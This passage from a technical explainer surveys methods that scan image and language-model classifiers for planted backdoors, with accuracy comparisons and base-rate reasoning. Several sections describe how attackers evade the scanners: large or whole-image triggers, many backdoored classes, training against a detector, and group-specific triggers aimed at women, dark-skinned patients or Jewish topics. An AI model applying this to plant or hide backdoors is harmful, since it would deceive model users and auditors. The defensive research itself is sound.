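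Ex-Ray needs about ten clean images per class. In Liu and colleagues' TrojAI tests, it took an average of 95 seconds per model, in addition to 337 seconds for ABS. But it can only check patterns that the first scanner has found. For butterfly triggers, Liu and colleagues had to allow ABS to use patterns covering up to half the image.

An attacker could also build the trigger from the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues tried this with pieces of a dog photograph and "dog" as the target class, and Ex-Ray became less reliable as the pieces grew. But the largest piece made even clean models label 70% of other images as dogs, so an attacker would gain little from adding a backdoor.

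### Triggers that change the whole image

Some triggers have no small mask. A blended trigger mixes a faint picture, such as a cartoon cat, into the entire image. Like the faint tint described earlier, it is large by Neural Cleanse's measure. The search may still detect the backdoor if a small part of the picture can activate it.

A warped trigger bends the image slightly, and Neural Cleanse's formula cannot describe it at any size. If the warp moves everything one pixel to the right, each pixel takes the old colour of the pixel to its left. That colour differs from image to image, so no single pattern δ contains the right colours for all of them. Input-dependent triggers cause the same problem because the attacker uses a generator to make a new pattern for each image.

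The team behind UNICORN had earlier proposed searching for what such triggers have in common inside the model. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, reason that if a trigger works on any image, the internal features that represent it must produce the target class regardless of the other features. Their method, FeatureRE, therefore divides the model in two, usually at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into internal features, and the second part, B, turns those features into class probabilities. For a candidate class t, FeatureRE minimises:

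ℓ(t, B((1 − M)·A(x) + M·v))

This resembles the Neural Cleanse objective, except that the mask M selects internal features instead of pixels and v holds their replacement values. The set of all feature combinations in which the selected features equal v is called a hyperplane. In three dimensions, for example, all the points at height 5 form a plane.

The difficulty is that internal features have no natural limits, unlike pixel colours. Some arbitrary combination of values might produce the target class even though no real image could produce those values. FeatureRE avoids this by training a second network, F, that alters images, and by setting v to the average of the selected features over the altered images. The search has three constraints:

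- each altered image must stay close to the original, as measured by the mean squared difference between their pixels
- the selected features must take nearly the same values in all the altered images
- the mask must stay small, so that it selects few features

FeatureRE flags a class if inserting v into the features of clean images sends more than 80% of them to that class. The scanner needs the model's parameters and a small labelled set of clean images; Wang, Mei and colleagues used ten per class when they repaired models. Their algorithm runs through every pair of source and target classes, which is 90 pairs for ten classes and 39,800 for 200.

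The evidence for the hyperplane comes from plots of six kinds of attack on one network design, in which most triggered images lie at a similar height and clean images do not. However, the vertical axis shows the activation of the neurons most important to the backdoor, so some separation is unsurprising. FeatureRE cannot represent a trigger whose internal features change with the rest of the image, because no fixed v would describe them.

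### Learning the form of the trigger

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose where to apply them. A function φ converts the image into another representation, the scanner stamps the pattern there, and the inverse function converts the result back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·δ)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. With other functions, a small mask can describe a photographic filter, a warp or a reduction in the number of colours. The function that suits the attacker's trigger isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

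This flexibility makes natural solutions a serious problem, because two networks that can redraw the image could draw an example of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires that converting an image to the new representation and back leave it almost unchanged, that the mask cover no more than 10% of that representation, and that the stamped image score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the original.

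UNICORN also looks for a small group of the model's internal features, about 10% of the total, that carry the trigger's effect. It combines these features from a stamped image with the remaining features from a different clean image, and requires the model to predict the target class from the mixture. Wang, Mei and colleagues first tested this idea on a model with a known patch trigger. When they replaced the other features with those of 100 random clean images, the model still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time.

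With this requirement, recovered triggers for one network design succeeded on 94.25% of images on average, compared with 64.56% without it. But the requirement alone wasn't enough for a model with a photographic-filter trigger. Adding it to Neural Cleanse raised the recovered pattern's success rate only from 63.63% to 70.35%, because the search still couldn't represent a filter.

UNICORN flags a class if the recovered trigger succeeds on more than 90% of images. It uses ten clean images per class by default. In one comparison, it took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. It cannot recover a trigger that changes the image's appearance too much, or one that its two networks cannot express as a fixed pattern in some representation.

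Neural Cleanse requires every class's pattern to succeed and then compares the patterns' sizes. UNICORN and FeatureRE instead limit the size and compare the success rate with a threshold chosen in advance. This avoids the outlier test, so in principle both can scan models with two classes, but the result depends on the threshold. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN's 90% threshold on models of one network design, trained on CIFAR-10.

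### Avoiding a separate search for every class

BTI-DBF (2024) first tries to separate the model's ordinary features from its backdoor features without choosing a target class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe how it searches for a feature mask M that minimises:

ℓ(y, B(M·A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − M)·A(x)))

Here y is the image's correct class, and B is only the model's final classification layer. The features M selects should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the remaining features should produce a wrong classification. BTI-DBF then trains a network to alter clean images so that their ordinary features stay the same and their backdoor features change as much as possible. If the model has a backdoor, the altered images should act like triggered images, and a scanner can check whether the model assigns them mostly to one class.

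Xu and colleagues found a flaw in this objective: nothing limits the size of M, so the search can select almost every feature. The remaining features are nearly all zeros, and the model gives wrong answers from them because they contain no information, whether or not it has a backdoor. In a model with a patch trigger, the size of the unrestricted mask reached 8,054 out of a maximum of 8,192. Adding a penalty on the size of M reduced it to 2,259. The corrected version still depends on the backdoor features being distinct enough for a mask to separate.

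Xu and colleagues instead propose BAN, which tests how the model behaves when its parameters change. BAN multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to make the model's errors on clean images as large as possible. In a backdoored model, some of these changes activate the shortcut, so the errors tend to fall on the target class, whereas a clean model's errors should be spread over many classes.

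The results varied between runs, so BAN also computes a feature mask with the corrected objective. It then gives the altered model only the features outside the mask, which should include any backdoor features. If the model assigns most images to one class, BAN flags that class as the target. For attacks that send each class to a different wrong class, BAN checks the predictions separately for each true class.

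BAN needs a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. It doesn't repeat the search for each class, which saves a lot of time on models with hundreds of classes. It also makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. This helps against attacks such as SSDT, which uses a different trigger for each image and affects only chosen source classes. SSDT's backdoor features therefore stay close to the ordinary ones.

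However, BAN returns a suspected target class and no trigger, so the scanner has nothing to inspect, stamp on new images or use in the retraining test. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed mask does not always separate ordinary features from backdoor features. BAN's result is harder to interpret on a model with two classes, because every misclassified image from one class is assigned to the other.

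### Searching for words

Text requires a different search because a scanner cannot change a token slightly. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradients can show how changing an embedding would change the output, but a slightly changed embedding usually corresponds to no token. Trying every combination is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

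Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, let each position in the trigger hold a weighted average of all the tokens' embeddings. Their method, DBS, can adjust the weights gradually, and at the end one token should have nearly all the weight. For each target class, it minimises the classification loss over the clean texts with this mixture inserted. The weight of token j is:

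αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/T) ÷ Σₖ exp(wₖ/T)

The search adjusts the numbers w. The temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread across the tokens. For example, if two tokens have w values of 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.1.

Neither a high nor a low temperature works by itself. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures of tokens with a very low loss, but these are not words, and the model's response to them means little because it was not trained on such inputs. At a low temperature, the search finds real tokens but tends to get stuck on ones that work poorly.

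DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it only while the loss stays small. The true trigger should have a low loss at every temperature, so it should remain among the solutions as the search narrows. If the loss rises and stays high, DBS restarts from a random point or raises the temperature again. This is possible because the loss a real trigger should reach is roughly known in advance, unlike the best achievable value in most optimisation problems.

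The method also benefits because inputs near the true trigger often activate the backdoor too. In TrojAI's research on why gradient searches succeed, Reese and colleagues similarly report that backdoored models' outputs often change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which gives the search a larger area to find.

DBS flags a model if the lowest loss for any class is below a threshold. Shen and colleagues learn this threshold from other models, so the scanner needs models already known to be clean or backdoored. It also needs a small set of clean texts and access to the parameters of the model it scans. DBS searches for a fixed sequence of tokens, so it cannot represent a trigger such as a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase, although it may still detect the backdoor if some sequence of tokens has the same effect.

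PICCOLO (2022) also replaces the choice of words with a continuous problem. Li, Yang and colleagues describe it as searching the space of embeddings, whereas DBS searches over weights on tokens. PICCOLO identifies likely trigger words, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. Like DBS, it needs a trigger made of words. Li, Yang and colleagues criticise it for using several settings chosen by experiment, without showing how much the results depend on them.

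### Removing the target class's own words

Li, Yang and colleagues' more basic objection is that earlier text searches do not exclude words typical of the target class, such as "Effective" in the film-review model with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A list of such words to exclude is hard to compile, and it could include words from the trigger itself. In that model, "seriously" alone produced a prediction of "positive" with a probability of at least 98%, so a filter that removed the most positive words would probably have removed it too.

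Their method, CSO-LLM, relies instead on the penalty that raised "seriously" to second place. The technique is called class subspace orthogonalisation. For a target class t and a candidate trigger z, it minimises:

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the correct class minus the average probability of t, over clean texts from other classes with z added. It approaches −1 when z reliably produces the target class. C(z) uses cosine similarity to compare two directions in one of the model's internal layers. The first is the direction in which z moves a text's representation, and the second is the direction from the text's original representation to those of ordinary texts of class t. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

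In the film-review model, "Effective" had the best value of M, at 0.241, and a C of 0.327. "Seriously" had an M of 0.798 and a C of 0.100. With λ set to 50, their scores are:

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8

Lower scores are better, so "Effective" fell to 2,354th, far behind "seriously". M lies between −1 and 1, so at this setting a difference of 0.04 in C outweighs any possible difference in M.

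The penalty removes the part of a trigger's effect that comes from the target class's natural features. In a clean model, or for a non-target class, little effect remains, so the search cannot find a trigger that works well. For the real target class, the backdoor's effect remains. CSO-LLM therefore uses J to find candidates but decides using only their margin, −M.

If there are at least five classes, the method estimates how the margins vary across all classes except the one with the largest margin. It flags the model if that largest margin would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With fewer classes, it flags the model if the largest margin is above 0.9. In a two-class model, a margin of 0.9 corresponds to an average probability of about 95% for the wrong answer.

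CSO-LLM has two versions. The discrete version scores every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these in every order, keeps the best 20 results, and repeats until the score improves by less than 5%. The continuous version builds the trigger from embeddings by gradient descent. For one small language model, it took 20 minutes and the discrete version took 1,400, but only the discrete version returns a trigger in words.

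The scanner needs 50 clean examples and access to the suspect model's parameters, but no reference models. To choose λ and the internal layer, Li, Yang and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known test backdoor in some of them, and select the settings that best distinguish the copies with the planted backdoor from the rest.

CSO-LLM works only when the language model acts as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers. For the Qwen3 models, Li, Yang and colleagues also limited the search to about 58,000 English tokens, so it cannot recover a trigger in another script. The penalty can also make the search miss triggers whose words are typical of the target class. Both versions missed "fabulous magnificent", for which the target class was "positive". That backdoor was less well hidden in other ways, because other positive words also activated it, with a median success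 rate of 42%. ONION, a filter that looks for words that do not fit their context, removed the trigger from incoming texts.

### Matching the search to the model

Someone scanning a model rarely knows what form a trigger would take. Xu and colleagues found that newer methods based on internal features can do worse than Neural Cleanse on simple patches, which leave weaker traces in those features than warps do. For images, it therefore makes sense to start with a patch search and add a method for whole-image triggers. Each added method raises the chance of a false alarm, so a model that only one method flags needs the further checks described for Neural Cleanse.

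The table suggests where to start. For models with two classes, it favours methods that do not compare one class with the rest.

| Data | Number of classes | Suspected trigger | Method | Main requirement or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | About ten or more | Small patch in any position | Neural Cleanse | Most classes must be clean |
| Images | About ten or more | Simple shape in a corner | TABOR | Does not cover irregular or central triggers |
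| Images | Two | Small patch or faint change to the whole image | Xiang and colleagues' transferability test | Needs a separate version for each kind of trigger |
| Images | Any | Object, reflection or other large feature | ABS followed by Ex-Ray | ABS must first find a pattern that works |
| Images | Up to a few dozen | Filter or warp | UNICORN or FeatureRE | Depends on a fixed success threshold |
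| Images | Hundreds | Unknown, or different for each image | BAN | Does not return a trigger |
| Text | Any | Fixed words, with reference models available | DBS | Does not exclude words typical of the target class |
| Text | Any fixed set of one-token answers | Ordinary phrase, with no reference models | CSO-LLM | Can miss triggers made of the target class's own words |
| Text | Any | Words typical of the target class | ONION, applied to incoming texts | Examines inputs during use, not the model beforehand |

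## How accurate the scans are, and what a clean result shows

Researchers mostly measure scanners' accuracy on models they trained themselves. How well the results apply to a model of unknown origin depends on the kind of trigger an attacker would have used and on how common backdoors are.

### Measures of accuracy

A true positive is a backdoored model that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it passes. A false positive, or false alarm, is a clean model that it flags, and a true negative is a clean model that it passes. Detection accuracy is the fraction of all models that are true positives or true negatives.

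A scanner that detects no backdoors can still have a high accuracy if most of the models it scans are clean. In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with other methods on sets of 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. In one set, the trigger was a photographic filter. ABS flagged 13 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones, for an accuracy of 33 ÷ 40, or about 83%. K-Arm, a trigger search that concentrates on the most promising classes, flagged nothing and still scored 50%, because half the models were clean. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, flagging nothing would score 99%. Two separate rates are safer to use: the true positive rate, which is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models that it flags.

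Some scanners return a score, such as the probability of a backdoor, and the user chooses the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

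The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a scanner gave every backdoored model a probability of 2% and every clean model 1%, its AUC would be perfect, but anyone who took the probabilities literally would miss every backdoor. Cross-entropy, the loss Neural Cleanse uses in its search, can measure how wrong the probabilities are. For a scanner, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. A scanner that always answered 50% would score 0.69, while the one with the perfect AUC would score about 1.96 if half the models had backdoors.

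### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI tested scanners in competitive rounds that covered image classifiers, several kinds of text model, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and eventually large language models. The evaluators used models withheld from the scanners' developers, which matters because developers can easily tune a scanner to models they have already seen. NIST also hosted a public leaderboard for outside researchers. Three groups developed trigger inversion methods: SRI International, a joint team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, and Indiana University Bloomington.

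Reese and colleagues compared inversion with other methods, mainly weight analysis, and a method can outperform the alternatives and still miss many backdoors. They also report that a technique that works well in one domain, such as image recognition, often fails in another, such as language. Even when the general idea carried over, the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. A method's good score on images is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on text.

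### Scores for different kinds of image trigger

The table combines results from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) and Xu and colleagues (2024). Both groups used CIFAR-10 and the ResNet18 network design. Each figure is the number of models flagged out of 20, so a high figure is good in every column except the last. A dash means the comparison did not include that trigger.

| Method | Year of results | Patch | Blended picture | Photographic filter | Warp | Different for each image | Reduced colours | Clean models flagged |
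|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 2022 | 18 | – | 13 | 11 | 3 | – | 0 |
| TABOR | 2022 | 20 | – | 5 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| K-Arm | 2022 | 20 | – | 0 | 9 | 2 | – | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2022 | 20 | – | 18 | 18 | 19 | – | 1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 2024 | 20 | 20 | – | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TABOR | 2024 | 20 | 20 | – | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2024 | 14 | 20 | – | 15 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| UNICORN | 2024 | 18 | 19 | – | 20 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
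| BTI-DBF (corrected) | 2024 | 18 | 20 | – | 18 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| BAN | 2024 | 20 | 18 | – | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Methods that search for patches find nearly all patch triggers but almost none of the triggers that differ for each image. Neural Cleanse detected warps better than expected from its formula, presumably because some fixed pattern also activated those backdoors. In the 2022 results, TABOR flagged 3 of 20 models with warps and 3 of 20 clean models, so its alarms were not evidence of a warp.

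Xu and colleagues repeated their tests on two other network designs, for a total of 300 backdoored and 60 clean models. BAN flagged 290 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. The corrected BTI-DBF flagged 260 backdoored and 9 clean models, UNICORN 243 and 20, FeatureRE 211 and 10, and Neural Cleanse 158 and none. UNICORN found many more backdoors than Neural Cleanse but also flagged a third of the clean models. The paper's average scores, 79% for UNICORN and 61% for Neural Cleanse, partly obscure these false alarms because clean models make up only a sixth of the total.

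The methods differed most on SSDT, an attack that affects only chosen source classes. BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected the backdoor in all 20 models, while Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected it in none.

### Different scores for the same method

FeatureRE found all 20 patch backdoors in its developers' tests but only 14 in Xu and colleagues' tests, which used the same dataset and network design. With the clean models included, its accuracy on patches was 98% in the first tests and 80% in the second. Patches leave weak traces in a model's internal features, which would explain why FeatureRE has more trouble detecting patches than warps, but not why it found them all in its developers' tests.

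Different settings could account for some of the gap. When Wang, Mei and colleagues varied how far FeatureRE's altered images could stray from the originals, the strictest limit gave 18 detections and no false alarms, and the loosest gave 20 detections and 3 false alarms. Accuracy also fell significantly with fewer than ten clean images per class. But each group trained its own backdoored models, and differences between those models could matter just as much, so the published results do not establish the cause of the gap.

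A single detail can greatly affect how many triggers a scan finds. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the original version of BTI-DBF found 5 of 20 patches, no blended pictures and 7 of 20 warps. Adding the penalty on the size of its feature mask raised these figures to 18, 20 and 18.

Each paper also ranks its own method first overall. Developers know how to tune their own method and may run its rivals on default settings. Wang, Mei and colleagues, for example, used the default settings from the original papers for all the rival methods. A result from a third group with no method in the comparison would be more convincing.

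An attacker may also know which scanner to expect. FeatureRE relies on the backdoor's internal features separating cleanly from the ordinary ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models to prevent that separation, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The training also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%. A buyer might notice the lower clean accuracy, but only if they had a good idea of how accurate the model should be.

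### Where Neural Cleanse stops working

Wang and colleagues tested several ways an attacker might defeat Neural Cleanse, including more complicated trigger patterns. When they replaced the white square trigger with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the method still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried. It also detected triangle and checkerboard triggers in the traffic-sign model.

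Large triggers helped the attacker evade detection. In the traffic-sign model, whose images measure 32×32 pixels, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4×4 to 16×16, and the recovered pattern grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14×14, or 19% of the image, the recovered pattern was no longer unusually small compared with the patterns for clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

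The limit on detectable trigger size varies between models because it depends on how large the patterns for clean classes are. Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face model, which has 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in the handwritten-digit model, which has ten. Wang and colleagues explain that with more classes, a pattern has to be larger to send all the others to one class, so a larger trigger still stands out. Large patches are also easier for people to see, they note, but that is little protection if nobody looks at the images.

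Backdooring many classes at once defeats the outlier test in a different way. Suppose that five of a model's ten classes have backdoors and the searches produce these invented sizes:

12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 90, 93, 95, 99, 104

The median is 53 and the median absolute deviation is 40, so the smallest pattern has an anomaly index of only 0.7. In practice, the test fails well before half the classes have backdoors, because pattern sizes also vary among clean classes. It still worked with backdoors in 3 of 10 classes in the digit model, 8 of 43 in the traffic-sign model, 24 of 65 in the smaller face model and 375 of 1,283 in the larger one.

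The searches still worked in these models. In the traffic-sign model, they found a smaller pattern for every backdoored class than for any clean one, and the patterns resembled the real triggers. A person looking at them could have spotted the problem that the outlier test missed. Wang and colleagues also tested a model with backdoors in all 43 traffic-sign classes. Retraining it with all the recovered patterns reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%, so a cautious owner could repair every class without first deciding which were suspicious.

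Finally, they gave one class nine triggers, each a white 4×4 square in a different place. Each worked on more than 90% of images. A single scan found and removed only one. After three rounds of scanning and retraining, every trigger's success rate was below 5%. So extra triggers for the same class do little to hide a backdoor, but they make a single repair unreliable.

### Backdoors that use natural features

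Detecting a backdoor by the size of its trigger is harder when the trigger is a feature that already occurs in ordinary images. Nobody has to alter an image to activate this kind of backdoor, which Sun, Sun and colleagues call a semantic backdoor in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (2024). One of their models labels green cars as frogs, and another labels T-shirts with horizontal stripes as pullovers.

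The green paint on a car has no fixed size, shape or position, so a mask that reproduced it would have to cover much of the image, and a pattern that fitted one car would not fit the next. The backdoor also works only on cars, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model label images from all the other classes as frogs. The backdoor may therefore not make the pattern that the search finds any smaller.

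Alarms from two existing scanners, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, were practically useless when Sun and colleagues tested them on 14 models with semantic backdoors and 7 clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged one backdoored model, for the wrong target class, and three clean models. K-Arm flagged seven backdoored models, all for the wrong classes, and three clean models.

Ex-Ray, which compares internal features, did better. It gave nine of the backdoored models a probability above 60% and all the clean ones below 50%. Its published scores give an AUC of about 0.83, since the backdoored model had the higher score in 81 of the 98 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. Its cross-entropy is about 0.52, only moderately better than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time, mainly because it gave four of the backdoored models (two for sign language and two for photographs of objects) probabilities below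 25%.

Sun and colleagues' own method, SODA, detects backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It changes the activation of each neuron in a late layer, measures the effect on every class, and looks for a class whose pattern of effects differs from the rest. In a model that read an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the pattern for the digit 3 had a correlation of 0.45 with the average pattern, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the other digits. SODA identified the source and target classes in all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. However, Sun and colleagues chose the triggers by hand, so all of them were features that people can easily name. SODA also needed a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set.

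Testing on clean data could also reveal a semantic backdoor, though not one that depends on an artificial patch. For example, a buyer with enough photographs of green cars would see the model classify them as frogs. Sun and colleagues do not assume that the scanner has such photographs, because an attacker would choose a rare feature. It may still be worth checking whether a model's errors vary with colour, background or lighting before concluding that they are random.

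### Scores on language models

In work published in 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on language models used as classifiers. They trained ten clean models and sets of ten backdoored ones. The sets differed in the trigger, how the poisoned examples were labelled and, in the two-class task, the amount of poisoning. The two triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". They counted a detection only if the scanner also identified the right target class.

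The table gives totals for two tasks. Flan-T5-small labels text as positive or negative, and Qwen3-4B, a larger model, sorts questions into seven topics. CLIBE is a scanner that works on a model's internal activations.

| Method | Two classes: backdoors detected (of 80) | Two classes: clean models flagged (of 10) | Seven classes: backdoors detected (of 40) | Seven classes: clean models flagged (of 10) |
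|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 6 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

PICCOLO found two thirds of the backdoors in the two-class task but almost none in the topic classification task, so its two-class results would have been a poor basis for choosing it to scan a topic classifier. DBS and CLIBE flagged most or all of the clean models. Both depend on thresholds that normally come from reference models, so poor thresholds may partly explain this.

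The discrete version of CSO-LLM also recovered the actual trigger much more often than DBS. For "Tell me seriously" in the seven-class task, it found 25 of the 30 trigger words across one set of ten models and all 30 across the other, while DBS found none in the first set and one in the second. But the test set has few clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all ten in a set of ten about one time in nine. CSO-LLM also detected none of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent".

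### Small triggers in clean models

Natural triggers in a clean model can be as strong as planted ones. Li, Yang and colleagues searched a backdoored film-review classifier and a clean version for the three-token combinations that most changed their answers. In both models, the best combination gave the wrong answer an average probability of more than 99.8%. The attacker's phrase, "Tell me seriously", ranked only 1,892nd among the three-token combinations in the backdoored model.

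A scanner that measures only how strongly a trigger works will therefore raise false alarms. Li, Yang and colleagues ran the discrete version of CSO-LLM without its penalty for words typical of the target class. In both tasks, it flagged all ten clean models and never identified the correct target class in a backdoored model.

Natural triggers may also explain why UNICORN, with its flexible search, flagged so many of Xu and colleagues' clean models. Limiting trigger size excludes some natural triggers, but not small ones. A second scan may not help either, because a natural trigger that causes a false alarm with one method may also cause one with another.

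Such an alarm can still be useful, since attackers can exploit natural triggers too. Reese and colleagues found that some of TrojAI's methods could help find and fix such flaws. A model's owner may therefore want to repair it after a false alarm, but the alarm does not justify accusing the supplier.

### How much to trust an alarm or a clean result

Most tests use roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose that a scan catches 98% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, about 96% of its alarms are correct. If only 1 in 100 does, a batch of 10,000 models gives these results:

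| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Clean models | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| All models | 494 | 9,506 | 10,000 |

Only 98 of the 494 alarms are correct. The scan is still useful because it leaves fewer than 500 models to examine closely, each with about a 20% chance of having a backdoor, up from 1% before the scan. But rejecting every flagged model would discard about four clean models for each backdoored one.

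If a second scan had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, an alarm from both would be much more convincing, and about 86% of the models they both flagged would have backdoors. Natural triggers make independence doubtful, so the real figure is probably lower. Another search of the same type is likely to add less than a check that uses different evidence, such as where the model came from or whether the recovered pattern resembles the target class.

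The false positive rate is crucial, but small tests measure it imprecisely. BAN flagged none of Xu and colleagues' 60 clean models, but a scanner with a true false positive rate of 4% would also flag none of them about one time in twelve. At that rate, most of its alarms would be wrong if 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, and an even larger share would be wrong if backdoors were rarer.

In the same example, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.02%, because only 2 of the 9,506 models that pass have one. This assumes that the scan catches 98% of backdoors of every type. If half of the 100 backdoored models used a trigger that the scan never detects, 51 of them would pass, and a clean result would lower the probability only to about 0.5%. For a trigger that differs for each image, a clean result from Neural Cleanse would hardly change the probability, since the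 method flagged none of the 60 models with such triggers in Xu and colleagues' tests.

A clean result is therefore informative only about the kinds of trigger the scan has been shown to find, on similar models and with similar amounts of clean data. Anyone reporting one should give the method, its settings, the triggers it covers and the success rates of the recovered patterns. Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to depend on any single safeguard. They recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's origin, filtering inputs and continuing to monitor the model after deployment.

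Theory also limits what any scan can establish. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently, no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain backdoored image classifiers from clean reference models, even with access to every parameter. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for single-layer networks with random weights, while the new proof covers kinds of network in practical use. In experiments, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did only slightly better than guessing on these backdoors, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. A clean result therefore cannot prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor, however thorough the scan. The proof covers only certain backdoors, though, and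 does not show how often attackers use them.

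## Why a search over a whole class misses a trigger tied to one group

A class-wide search pools clean inputs from every group and looks for one pattern that changes the label on nearly all of them. It misses a group-specific trigger because that trigger changes the label only on one group's inputs. The scanner usually has class labels but no group labels, so it cannot separate the target group's inputs from the rest.

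### How group-specific backdoors behave

*TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested group-specific backdoors in image classifiers. One model sorted face photographs from the FairFace dataset into five age bands. The target group was female and the target class was 0–9 years. When the trigger was present, the model put 97.13% of female faces in the 0–9 band, but only 22.06% of male faces. Two other models diagnosed skin conditions. The trigger caused one to falsely diagnose malignancy in patients with dark skin, and the other to falsely diagnose a skin cancer in patients under 20.

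Xue and colleagues did the same for text in BadFair. They tested the filter that passes toxic comments on Jewish topics, a sentiment classifier that labels text about women as negative, and a news classifier that labels articles about Asia as sport.

The table gives percentage results for ResNet-18 on images and RoBERTa, a small language model, on text.

| Task | Target group | Target class | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of backdoored model on clean inputs | Attack success, target group | Attack success, everyone else |
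|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces | Female | 0–9 years | 71.74 | 71.62 | 97.13 | 22.06 |
| Skin lesions, by skin colour | Dark skin | Malignant | 80.43 | 79.94 | 93.56 | 12.35 |
| Skin lesions, by age | Under 20 | One skin cancer | 86.79 | 86.37 | 88.90 | 4.28 |
| Toxic comments | Jewish topics | Harmless | 89.3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 21.8 |
| Sentiment | Female | Negative | 86.9 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 27.1 |
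| News topics | Asia | Sport | 89.8 | 87.2 | 95.5 | 13.6 |

The backdoor lowered each model's accuracy on clean inputs by between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points. The success rates also include triggered inputs that already belong to the target class. Some of the male faces were presumably boys under ten, so the trigger itself accounts for less than 22.06%.

These models receive no record of anyone's sex, skin colour or religion and have to infer it from the photograph or text, so a backdoor tied to one group depends on both the trigger and the group's own features. A model doesn't automatically learn this combination when an attacker tampers with only one group's data, so confining the trigger to that group takes a more deliberate attack. When Zheng and colleagues poisoned only female faces, the trigger worked on 99.62% of female faces and 98.88% of male ones. A class-wide search should find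 that backdoor as easily as an ordinary one.

### The trigger on a mixed sample

Let p be the target group's share of the scanner's sample, a the trigger's success rate on that group and b its success rate on everyone else. The share of the whole sample that the trigger flips is:

p·a + (1 − p)·b

In the FairFace model, the trigger flips about 59.6% of an even mix of female and male faces (0.5 × 97.13 + 0.5 × 22.06), but Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that flips at least 99%.

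Out of 1,000 photographs, half of them of female faces, the trigger flips about 486 female faces and 110 male ones. The search accepts only a pattern that flips at least 990. Only 14 of the remaining 404 photographs show female faces, so an accepted pattern must also flip at least 380 of the 390 male faces on which the trigger fails.

Any pattern that flips 99% of an evenly mixed sample must flip at least 98% of the male faces, so it can't be smaller than the smallest pattern that flips 98% of them. If the model classifies male faces much as a clean model would, that smallest pattern should be about as large as the pattern for an ordinary class.

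During the search, the pattern shrinks towards the attacker's small patch until the network labels the male faces correctly again and the success rate drops below 99%. The search then lets the pattern grow back, so the smallest pattern it keeps works on both sexes.

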